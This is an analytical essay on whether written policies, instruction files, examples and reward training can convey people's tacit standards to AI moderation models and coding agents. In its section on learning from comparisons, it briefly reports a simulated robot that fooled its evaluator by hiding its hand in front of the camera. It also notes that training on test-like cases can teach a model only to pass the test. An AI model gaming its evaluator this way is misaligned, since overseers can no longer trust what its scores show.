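Training can make a model better at reading policies. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to interpret whatever policy it is given instead of memorising one. They report that it matched or beat leading models in seven areas of harmful content, despite being about 1% of their size.

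According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company similarly rewarded an internal model for reaching the same verdicts as human experts who applied its policies, then released open models based on this method. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a model had to classify each text correctly under several policies at once. The larger open model succeeded on 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the general-purpose model it was built from and 52.2% for the internal model. These scores look low partly because a mistake on one policy makes the whole answer wrong. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would score only 47%.

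Both models were given the policies, so the improvement from 32.5% to 46.3% came from changing the model. Training on the experts' judgments must therefore have taught the model some of what they knew about applying a policy. But that training was not specific to one policy. OpenAI says that its models can apply policies written by developers, and it has since released ready-made policies, announced in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

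OpenAI also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its policy-reading models, especially on complex risks, but it doesn't say by how much. Perhaps the labels contain distinctions that the policy leaves out, or perhaps the model misapplies distinctions that the policy states. Improving the policy would help only in the first case. The articulability gap that Spangher and colleagues measured is ambiguous in the same way. A platform's choice between a trained classifier and a policy-reading model also depends on how often its rules change, because the classifier needs new labels each time.

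### Are prohibitions easier to write?

Moderation policies consist mostly of prohibitions. Cheng (2026) argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that prohibitions can be specified in a way that preferences cannot. Which reply is better depends on who is asking and why, and a reply's qualities interact. For example, the right amount of detail depends on what the user already knows. Cheng concludes that no finite set of rules or examples could capture such preferences. By contrast, Cheng treats errors as separate from one another, checkable one at a time, and wrong in any context. Each new prohibition removes some possible replies without readmitting any removed earlier, so after enough prohibitions, almost any remaining reply should be acceptable.

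The last step of the argument does not follow. A list of prohibitions can keep growing and still permit many poor replies. A blank reply, for example, breaks very few prohibitions. The list can also rule out good replies, as "Never give a list" would. Cheng accepts that prohibitions may not work well for helpfulness, creativity and tone, and proposes them mainly for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency.

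Cheng's evidence includes an experiment in which a model learned mathematics as well from penalties for wrong answers as other models did from standard training. This shows that penalties are an effective way to train, but not that errors are easier to describe, because a program that can recognise a wrong answer to a maths problem can also recognise a right one.

Prohibitions also depend on context more than Cheng acknowledges, as the insults in the esports chat show. Whether an instruction is positive or negative has little to do with how easy it is to apply. "Do not be patronising" takes as much judgment as "be tactful", while anyone can check whether a reply follows "include the number of a crisis line". A developer could turn every preference into a prohibition by writing "do not send a reply if a better one is available".

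Zhang and colleagues' results give Cheng's view some support. On the safety comparisons, judges with model-written rubrics were right only 25% to 39% of the time, which is worse than guessing. With human-written rubrics they were right 89% to 95% of the time, mostly higher than in other areas. People could evidently state when a model should refuse a request. But there were only about 80 of these comparisons, and the annotators wrote a new rubric for each request rather than one list of prohibitions that would work for requests they had never seen.

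One clear advantage of prohibitions is that a developer can make them absolute. A reply that breaks one is then rejected, however good it is otherwise, and nobody has to decide how much the prohibition weighs against brevity or warmth. This works as long as at least one available reply breaks none of them. But like Sibley's checklists for taste, prohibitions can only rule things out. A ban on cruelty would not exclude the reply with five suggestions, so the developer would still need another way to get the better reply chosen.

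## Does more project documentation tell AI agents what experienced colleagues know?

Software developers now give much of their work to coding agents, AI systems that read a project's files, edit its code and run its tests. Many projects keep a file of instructions for these agents. An experienced colleague also knows things found in neither the code nor the instructions, such as why someone chose an odd design five years ago and who would complain if it changed. If agents fall short of such colleagues only because this knowledge isn't written down, adding it to the documentation should close the gap.

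Shaw explains how things go missing by distinguishing the world, where people need something, from the machine that serves the need. People describe their need in a requirement, and engineers translate the requirement into a specification. Software can conform to the specification, but it is fit for its purpose only if it meets the original need.

One of her examples is a computer that controlled a chemical reactor. The requirement was "If a fault occurs, leave all controlled variables as they were." The engineers meant the temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought it meant settings such as the position of a valve. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the valve that lets in catalyst. The computer left it open, and the reactor overheated. One more sentence would have prevented this, but presumably each group thought the meaning was obvious.

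An agent can infer what Shaw calls implicit context by searching a project's records, but it can't infer tacit context, which nobody documented. Papers at a 2026 software architecture conference reported using AI to work out the design of systems from their code. The AI largely succeeded in finding the parts and their dependencies, but largely failed to recover the abstractions that had led to that structure. Other knowledge leaves no trace in a project's own files. For example, when an engineer named Binns changed data that his component collected for internal use, other teams complained because their software had come to depend on that data.

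Shaw also recalls visiting a chemical company whose newly installed central control room gave it less control over the plant than expected. Experienced operators had anticipated problems by noticing a new smell, a change of sound or a whiff of oil as they walked around, and none of these signs reached the control room.

A written record can miss this kind of knowledge, but the operators had not lost their criteria, because they still knew what a whiff of oil meant even though they could no longer smell it. An agent that sees only a project's files has a similar problem, since it never hears the customers complain. Explaining what makes a complaint serious would not help it much unless someone also passed on the complaints.

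### What instruction files change

Instruction files are usually named AGENTS.md, and more than 60,000 public projects have one. The file typically contains an overview of the code, build and test commands, and style rules. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help. It used 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such a file, and 300 tasks from popular projects without one. Four combinations of agent and model attempted the tasks with and without a file, and succeeded if their code passed a set of tests.

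Files written by a model lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on the popular projects and 2% on the others, and raised costs by 20% and 23%. The developers' own files raised success by 2.4% and costs by up to 19%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average cost of a task rose from $1.15 to $1.30. None of the changes in success differed significantly from zero, but the developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones.

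The files changed how the agents worked. Agents used the package manager uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains the higher cost. Project overviews did not help them find the relevant files sooner, probably because they could navigate the project by searching. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only what an agent could not learn from the rest of the project, such as an unusual convention.

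A smaller experiment had a similar result. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, gave two newer agents tasks from three projects, with either no guidance, the full instruction file, or a set of pages to consult as needed. For two of the projects, these pages were far longer than the file.

| Tasks passed | No guidance | Full file | Pages to consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
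| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

With only 17 tasks, the experiment would have missed even a 30-point improvement 43% of the time, so the table alone is weak evidence that the files don't help. Khatri also looked at attempts that nearly passed and concluded that the agents lacked skill rather than knowledge of the project. In one case, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that tried again after a failure. Khatri counts this as a poor design choice. But a maintainer could have put "renew tokens before they expire" in the file, so whether a failure reflects missing skill or missing documentation depends on what one expects a good programmer to work out alone.

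One sentence in the instructions file for a project called opshin did seem to save time. It warned that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67, and its average time fell from 45 minutes to 34. This comes from only five tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern after the fact. Still, it fits the advice in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which no longer assumes that a standing file is useful but says that narrow rules could plausibly help by preventing a particular failure.

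These experiments could hardly have shown whether an instruction file makes maintainers more willing to accept an agent's code, which is the benefit that matters most here. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite each task as a detailed description and then write tests that any correct solution should pass. An agent could ignore most of a project's conventions and still succeed as long as its code worked.

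### What maintainers turn down

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three open-source projects to review 296 patches written by AI models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. Of the AI patches, 265 had passed automated tests. METR concludes that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of these, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions.

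The maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it did not properly fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was too long or did not follow the project's standards. Only the last has much to do with unwritten standards. In the other cases, the automated tests had missed a fault. The agents also had just one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could probably solve many of the problems with quality and standards.

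METR measured the maintainers' inconsistency by giving them 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%, but rated about 85% of the 47 as at least four fifths of the way to being acceptable, so they seem to have disagreed with the earlier decisions mostly over finishing touches.

Averaged over the models, the share of tasks on which maintainers would merge the AI's patch was 34.9 percentage points lower than the share on which it passed the tests. When METR divides the maintainers' figure by 68% to allow for their inconsistency, the gap shrinks to 24.2 points. As a rough estimate, inconsistency could therefore account for just under a third of the gap, if it affects AI patches as much as human ones. Some of that inconsistency may not be disagreement about standards, because the maintainers were reviewing old problems without their usual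 automated checks.

### Forty hours of criteria for one task

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has gone further in putting maintainers' standards into words. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from their own projects, with criteria for deciding whether a solution was good enough to merge. Each developer spent over 40 hours per task. Developers tested their criteria by trying to pass with a deliberately bad solution, then checking that a good but unusual one would not fail. Programs check some of the criteria, and a language model judges others, such as whether the code is readable. The agent sees a short description of the task and the project's guidelines for testing and style, but not the criteria.

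In one task, the agent had to write a helper function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning in the program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user would see the same text either way, but if somebody later changed the helper to write to a file, the remaining lines would still go to the error output. Most programmers would see the fault after reading that explanation, and the reason for the criterion can be stated in one sentence. An agent could also have inferred it from the task, because the purpose of having one helper is to let people change how warnings work in one place.

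Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more criteria for a solution to meet. It puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting unstated conditions that an agent should infer from the instructions and the existing code. For example, if the same bug exists in a neighbouring part of the code, the agent should fix it there too. Claude Opus 5.5 led at first with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 at 49.1%, the best score in the company's comparison.

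A solution scores zero if it fails any essential criterion, and otherwise scores the weighted share of all criteria it meets, so the average score is not the share of solutions a maintainer would merge. Since no solution can score more than 100%, an average of 49.1% means that at least 49.1% of Fable 5.2's attempts met every essential criterion. The standard is also stricter in places than the projects' own. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged, and Cognition's reviewers often found overlooked edge cases in the original. Some of the human contributors might therefore have failed too.

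### Sorting what the agents lack

Some of the missing knowledge is what Collins calls relational, meaning that it could be written down but hasn't been. In principle, a better document could supply all of it. The 20-minute tests are an example that one project did write down. One could measure how much such knowledge matters on FrontierCode by showing agents the criteria before they start. Any improvement would be due to the added text, and the remaining failures would mostly reflect a lack of skill. But each of those criteria applies to only one task, while a maintainer writing general instructions has to guess what future tasks will need.

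An agent could infer other things from the code and its history, such as which existing functions to reuse or how the project usually handles errors. The thoroughness criteria by definition cover things an agent could infer this way, so failing to infer them probably explains a substantial part of the low scores on FrontierCode 2.0. Writing these things down might help a weak agent, but a better one would not need it. The inference may be harder in private code, because models cannot have learned a company's habits from public code. In Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026), which uses companies' private code, the best model succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts, but ten tasks are too few to tell whether unfamiliar conventions were the reason.

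Where maintainers disagree, a document can only record somebody's decision. METR's study estimates that such disagreement accounts for up to a third of the gap between tests and maintainers. It affects FrontierCode differently. Each task there has one fixed set of criteria, so an agent may lose marks for breaking a rule that another maintainer of the same project would not have written.

Standards that nobody can state explain none of the marks that agents lose on FrontierCode, because agents can lose marks only on written criteria. An objection that a maintainer couldn't put into words never became a criterion, so a high score would not prove that an agent had learned everything its colleagues know. The present scores also give no evidence that the missing knowledge is beyond words. METR's study is more informative because the maintainers could reject any patch they disliked. They chose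 a reason for each rejection and commented in their own words. Some rejections went into a category for other, undocumented failures, which could include a few that the maintainers were unable to explain. But choosing the label "poor quality" doesn't provide a rule for judging the next patch either.

Much of the shortfall would remain even if agents knew the project well. An agent can understand what the maintainers want and still write code with a bug in it, as many of METR's rejected patches and Khatri's near misses show.

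### Better documents or better readers

On FrontierCode, every model gets the same task descriptions and guidelines, so better documents cannot explain why one model scores higher than another. SWE-2 is an especially clear example, because Cognition made it by further training an existing model, Kimi K3. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), this training raised the model's score on the main part of FrontierCode 1.1, an earlier version of the benchmark, from 44.2% to 50.0%, with no change to the documents.

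It is less clear what SWE-2 got better at. It also gained 5.8 points on Terminal-Bench 4, a test that Cognition describes as spelling out what the agent should do. This suggests that SWE-2 became a better programmer in general, not just better at guessing what maintainers want. But the two abilities are not the same, since Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4, about twice SWE-2's 27.3%, yet was less than one point ahead on FrontierCode. Cognition built both SWE-2 and FrontierCode, so SWE-2 may also be unusually well suited to Cognition's idea of good code.

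The scores are therefore rising because the agents have improved, whether at reading or at programming. Developers may be writing better instruction files too, but the controlled experiments show little sign that files raise the share of tasks agents pass. Better agents will still need some help from people. No agent could have worked out from Binns's code alone that other teams relied on his private data, which Binns himself learned only when they complained.

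## What do examples and practice convey that descriptions do not?

A new maintainer on a software project learns much of its standard by watching which patches her colleagues merge and which they send back. She may read in the instruction file that functions should be short, but she learns how short from the patches. People who think tacit criteria can't be put into words often cite this kind of learning. But a colleague who shows her a patch usually talks about it too, for example by asking for one like it but without the extra option.

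### Saying "like this"

In *Tacit Knowledge* (2013), Neil Gascoigne and Tim Thornton defend a middle position that relies on remarks of this kind. They agree that nobody can codify tacit knowledge in terms that hold regardless of context, but they think practitioners can articulate all of it in context, by demonstrating something and saying "do this, here, now". On this view, a reader who points to the five suggestions for the bereaved woman and says "not like that" has fully expressed her criterion, as long as her listener can see the suggestions too.

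*Tacit Knowledge Meets Analytic Kantianism* (2014) objects that this redefines tacit knowledge more than it explains it, and that it excludes most of Polanyi's examples. Esther Meek, who reviewed *Tacit Knowledge* as an admirer of Polanyi, thinks Gascoigne and Thornton have misread him. She argues that the clues people rely on interested Polanyi because nobody needs to articulate them. That may be right about how people know things, but someone who wants to pass on a criterion can describe the clues later, when no longer relying on them.

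*On tacit knowledge for philosophy of education* raises a different objection, about what "like this" conveys. It argues that Gascoigne and Thornton conflate what is conceptual with what a proposition can state. "Not like that" is a sentence, but what a listener learns from it depends on what he notices in the rejected suggestions. If there are five, he may think the problem is their number.

The middle position still matters a great deal for AI, because it changes what a prompt would have to contain. A swimming instructor has to demonstrate a stroke in water, but a demonstration of how to judge text is itself text, so a developer can paste it into the prompt. A user's message, two replies and a note of which reply is better might take 300 words, or about 400 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). A model that can process a million tokens at once has room for about 2,500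 such examples.

### What one pair leaves open

If the developer shows a model only the pair about the missed call, the model could learn that good replies contain no lists, that they include a question, or that they mention the day of the week. Like the pupil who was told to add two, the model can continue in many ways that fit what it has been shown.

More pairs help if they distinguish between these possibilities. If 1,024 rules fit the first pair and each further pair eliminates half of the remaining rules, ten more pairs leave a single rule. But if the worse reply always gives unrequested advice in a list, even a hundred more pairs would not show whether the fault is the advice or the list. The developer can settle that by saying which it is in one sentence, or by adding one pair in which a user asks for a list and the better reply provides it.

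Descriptions are worse than examples at conveying amounts. "Don't give too much advice" does not set a limit, but seeing one reply pass with a single suggestion and another fail with three leaves little doubt about similar cases. Examples need verdicts to show how much is acceptable. The business students who marked sample assignments at home could tell which was better, but without the tutors' grades, most did not know how good it was.

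A developer therefore has good reason to state in words which feature matters and to show with judged cases how much of it is acceptable.

### A judgment in eight billion numbers

A person has to make sense of an example before she can apply it to a new case, but some texts affect their recipient without anyone making sense of them. Collins discusses this in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* using the idea of strings, which he defines as "bits of stuff inscribed with patterns" (quoted in Thornton, 2013, *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*). A printed sentence, a spoken command and a computer file are all strings, and people can record any information as a string.

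Collins's example of a string that works in two ways is a sergeant major's shout of "'Shun!" New recruits interpret the command and come to attention. Thoroughly trained soldiers react by reflex, so the sergeant major brings them to attention without telling them anything. Similarly, new code gives a computer an ability without explaining anything to it.

A longer text sometimes conveys what a shorter one can't, but extra length doesn't always help. In an old joke, the regulars in a pub make each other laugh by calling out numbers, because each number stands for a funny story they all know. A stranger needs to hear the whole story. Collins thinks such cases tempt people to believe that a long enough text could convey anything. But a man who has read how to lift a 250-pound weight may still need six months of training to build the muscle, however long the manual is.

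An engineer can copy a reward model's weights, the numbers it has learned, to another computer instead of repeating the training. With the same software, that computer will score replies in the same way, apart from tiny rounding differences. The copy transmits the judgment more exactly than any teacher could, but does not explain it. The models that Spangher and colleagues trained on people's choices contain about eight billion numbers, and someone who read them all would still not know what makes a story gripping.

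Whether such a file makes the criterion explicit depends on what "explicit" means. Collins counts building a machine that does the job as one of four ways to make something explicit. Thornton replies with the example of a skilled typist who doesn't need to think about where the keys are. On Collins's account, her knowledge becomes less tacit when somebody elsewhere builds a typing machine, even though nothing about her has changed. Thornton thinks Collins has confused the typist's knowledge with the task she performs.

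Thornton's distinction applies to a reward model trained on a reader's verdicts. The model shows that a machine can do her task, but it leaves neither her nor the developer better able to say why she rejected the list. The developer may not care if she only wants to sort a million replies, but she still needs words to tell a colleague why a reply failed or to find out whether the model is rewarding the wrong thing.

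Collins, replying to two reviewers in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, accepts that machines can do much of a master baker's work. But he thinks that, as far as anyone can foresee, they cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, because that standard belongs to a society.

One of the reviewers, Henry, doubted in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties* that anyone could build a machine to reliably identify a rash that changed shape and appeared on different parts of the body. He also thought it impossible to derive a formula that predicts patients' satisfaction with their doctors, because satisfaction depends on what counts as kind behaviour in a doctor. He may be right that nobody will write such a formula. But neural networks now recognise many skin conditions in photographs, and signs of disease on X-rays, without anyone having written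 them a rule. The lack of a formula is therefore weak evidence that a machine cannot learn to predict which doctors patients will call kind.

### Nine hundred comparisons

Well before chatbots became popular, researchers had begun to train systems on judgments that nobody could spell out. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip by having a person watch pairs of short video clips and choose the one that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned the movement from about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula for a good backflip, but the robot trained on that formula did a much less elegant one.

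The method trains a network to give each clip a score, *r*, so that the scores predict the choices:

*probability that the person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))*

If the scores are equal, the predicted probability is 50%. A lead of 1 makes it 73%, and a lead of 2 makes it 88%. Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the person's choices as well as possible, and the robot then practises to get a high score. The formula has no terms for rotation or landing, so the same procedure works for jokes or condolences.

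But the scores can only reflect what the person noticed in the clips. Another simulated robot, meant to grasp an object, learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera so that it seemed to be grasping it. A written criterion would have worked better here, since anyone could have written that the hand must touch the object.

In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to language models, training versions of GPT-3 on examples of good replies and on people's rankings of other replies. People preferred the replies of one of these versions to those of a model more than a hundred times its size that had not had this training. The examples and rankings had conveyed something that the larger model either had not learned from its training text or did not use unless prompted.

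### Prompts, examples and training compared

Ouyang and colleagues also tested how much of this a prompt could achieve. People preferred the trained model's replies to those of GPT-3, an untrained model of the same size, 85% of the time. When GPT-3 was given a prompt with a few examples of how to follow instructions, that fell to 71%. The examples closed part of the gap, though GPT-3 was far worse at understanding prompts than current models are.

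Later models could read many more examples. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues put hundreds or thousands in a prompt and found large improvements over a few examples on many tasks. In one test they deliberately mislabelled financial news, so that good news counted as negative. With few examples the model tended to keep the labels' ordinary meanings, but with many it adopted the new ones. This result matters to a developer whose standard differs from the usual one, such as the esports chat owner who wants to allow most insults.

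Adding more examples does not always improve performance. On one set of news summaries, performance fell after about 50 examples, and the model began to invent dates and times. In 2024, Amanda Bertsch and colleagues found that models kept improving with thousands of examples when sorting texts into many categories. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on the examples, needed more of them to work well but could outperform a long prompt of examples once it had enough. Most of these tasks had agreed answers, so the results may not apply to judgments of taste.

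LLM judges that grade professional work are closer to the present question. In *Xpertbench* (2026), researchers at ByteDance gave an LLM judge a rubric for each task, mostly with 15 to 40 weighted items, and one marked answer. An expert had decided whether that answer met each item and explained why, and senior experts had checked the marking. The judge then marked other answers to the same task. It agreed with experts 52 percentage points more often than it disagreed, or 76% of the time if every comparison counted as one or the other.

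The researchers report that this was significantly better than judging without an example, but the main text does not give the score without one. Even that score would not isolate the effect of showing a case, because the one marked answer came with the expert's reasons, which gave the judge up to 40 explanations of how to read the rubric.

In the broadest comparison, Spangher and colleagues collected 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts in seven fields, including which patches maintainers merged, which papers won prizes and which jokes got votes. They compared learners that had the same judgments in different forms: the judgments themselves, a written summary of what people seemed to prefer, and a set of programs. A summary cannot contain more information about the judgments than the judgments do, so they expected the learner with the judgments themselves to do at least as well as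 the others.

Researchers estimate that words and programs can account for at least 85% of people's shared preference in programming, mathematics, journalism and law, and for between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Some programming and mathematics tasks still had gaps of over 25%. The researchers judge that gaps arise when work is novel, surprising or clearly written, qualities that are easy to name but hard to specify.

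Both models behind these figures learned from examples. Spangher and colleagues trained one on people's judgments to combine the written criteria into a prediction, so it learned how much each criterion counts. The other read the texts and could also use the scores on the criteria. The gap is therefore what learning directly from the texts adds once somebody has found good criteria and tuned their weights. A developer who writes a rubric and guesses the weights will probably see a larger gap.

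The written criteria also came from a long search. Several systems proposed criteria after examining judged texts, and one proposed more after going back to the texts it had misjudged. Few developers will have criteria from a comparable search. Spangher and colleagues also do not assume that the trained model has learned everything people share, so a better model or more judgments might widen the gap.

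### Reasons and stories

A text can give reasons as well as criteria and examples. The rule "Don't give a grieving person a list" fails when the person wants to know whom to call first. If the developer explains that answering with a list treats a confession as a request for instructions, a good reader can infer that a list is fine here, because this person did ask for instructions.

Anthropic relies on reasons of this kind in Claude's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how its model should think and act. The company says it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgment to imposing strict rules. It concedes that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, and it keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone make weapons that could kill many people. For most other matters, it tries to explain what it wants and why.

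A model trained to follow a rule might also learn something the rule's author never meant. Suppose Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this did not serve the person. Claude might learn the rule, but it might also learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, and apply that lesson elsewhere.

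In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested how well different kinds of training carry over to new situations. They trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. This reduced misbehaviour to about zero on a quite different test, with fictional dilemmas in which the model itself could misbehave. Training on documents about the constitution also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behaved well. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits.

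This is good evidence that explanatory text can shape behaviour in situations it does not describe. It also shows that examples closely resembling the test can teach a model to pass the test and little else. A story about a well-behaved AI system is an example too, but it can include what the character noticed and why it mattered. The results do not show which of these ingredients produced the effect. They also concern a model's conduct, and a model that has learned not to deceive people could still judge condolences poorly.

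Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some kinds of training transfer and others do not. But it is a reason not to expect a well-written document to work everywhere because it worked on one test. A developer who trains a model on an essay about condolence should also test it on users who are angry, or who are grieving for someone they disliked.

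### What the reader already shares

Reasons only help a reader who can follow them. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how hard it would be to give a computer a goal such as human happiness. If the programmer defined happiness using other human concepts, they would have to define those too, and keep going until every term was one the programming language contained. He thought that coding a complete human value in this way was hopelessly out of reach.

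Language models have made that kind of definition unnecessary for many purposes. A developer can simply use the word "happiness", as she can use "cruel". The models can also infer much that nobody states. Suppose a child asks a chatbot how to find the farm where the family's old dog has gone to live. A model that knows how families talk can suggest asking a parent, even if the developer wrote no rule about dead pets and kind lies. A short instruction such as "be tactful" works to the extent that the model shares this background.

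Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, doubts that reading can supply the right background. He observes that children first learn language and morals in a small group of people who trust one another and describe the world consistently, and that they meet the full range of opinion only later. A language model starts with the internet, where fringe views and shared values look much alike. Collins imagines a newborn who can miraculously read and has only the internet to learn from, and argues that this child would form no stable picture of the world either.

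He regards training on human judgments as a repair, which he calls retrospective socialisation. In one of his examples, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of pieces of text to workers in Kenya, who labelled what was toxic. He suggests that the workers and OpenAI's customers could agree on most of this because societies share many basic moral categories. This is a large concession, because if people can pass on part of their upbringing through labels, a model needs judgments from people who had that upbringing but does not need to have had it itself.

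Collins's argument about change is harder to answer. He holds that people keep up with a society's standards by taking part in it, and a model whose training has ended no longer takes part. Collins and Thorne argue that writing never catches up with practice, because by the time something like the TEA laser's short lead is common knowledge in print, scientists have developed new practices that nobody has written down.

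Collins and Thorne also claim that models seem to get cleverer because people write more down, not because the models reason better. In 2023 ChatGPT failed on a deliberately silly version of the Monty Hall probability puzzle, and later models solved it after people had discussed it online. When Collins and Thorne invented another version, models and people again gave very different answers. But models have since proved theorems for which nobody had written a proof, so new text cannot explain all of their progress. The point about delay does not depend on this claim, since even a brilliant reasoner has to find out what people now expect.

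How much the delay matters depends on how fast a standard changes. Much of what comforts a bereaved person has probably changed little in decades, while a software project can adopt a new convention in an afternoon. Spangher and colleagues found that the articulability gap tends to be larger where more people take part in the judgment (a correlation of 0.46), and they connect this with Collins's collective tacit knowledge. A simpler possibility is that a large crowd contains groups with different tastes, so a single set of written criteria may fit the whole crowd badly even if each group could state its own.

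Maintainers can keep a model up to date without making it a member of their group. They can add last week's accepted and rejected patches to its prompt, which is faster than retraining it. They still have to judge those patches themselves, or the examples will only repeat the model's existing judgments. Collins worries that machines will increasingly shape the standards of the people who use them. If most condolences people read come from chatbots, a reply with five suggestions may come to seem normal, and newly bereaved users may stop objecting to it.
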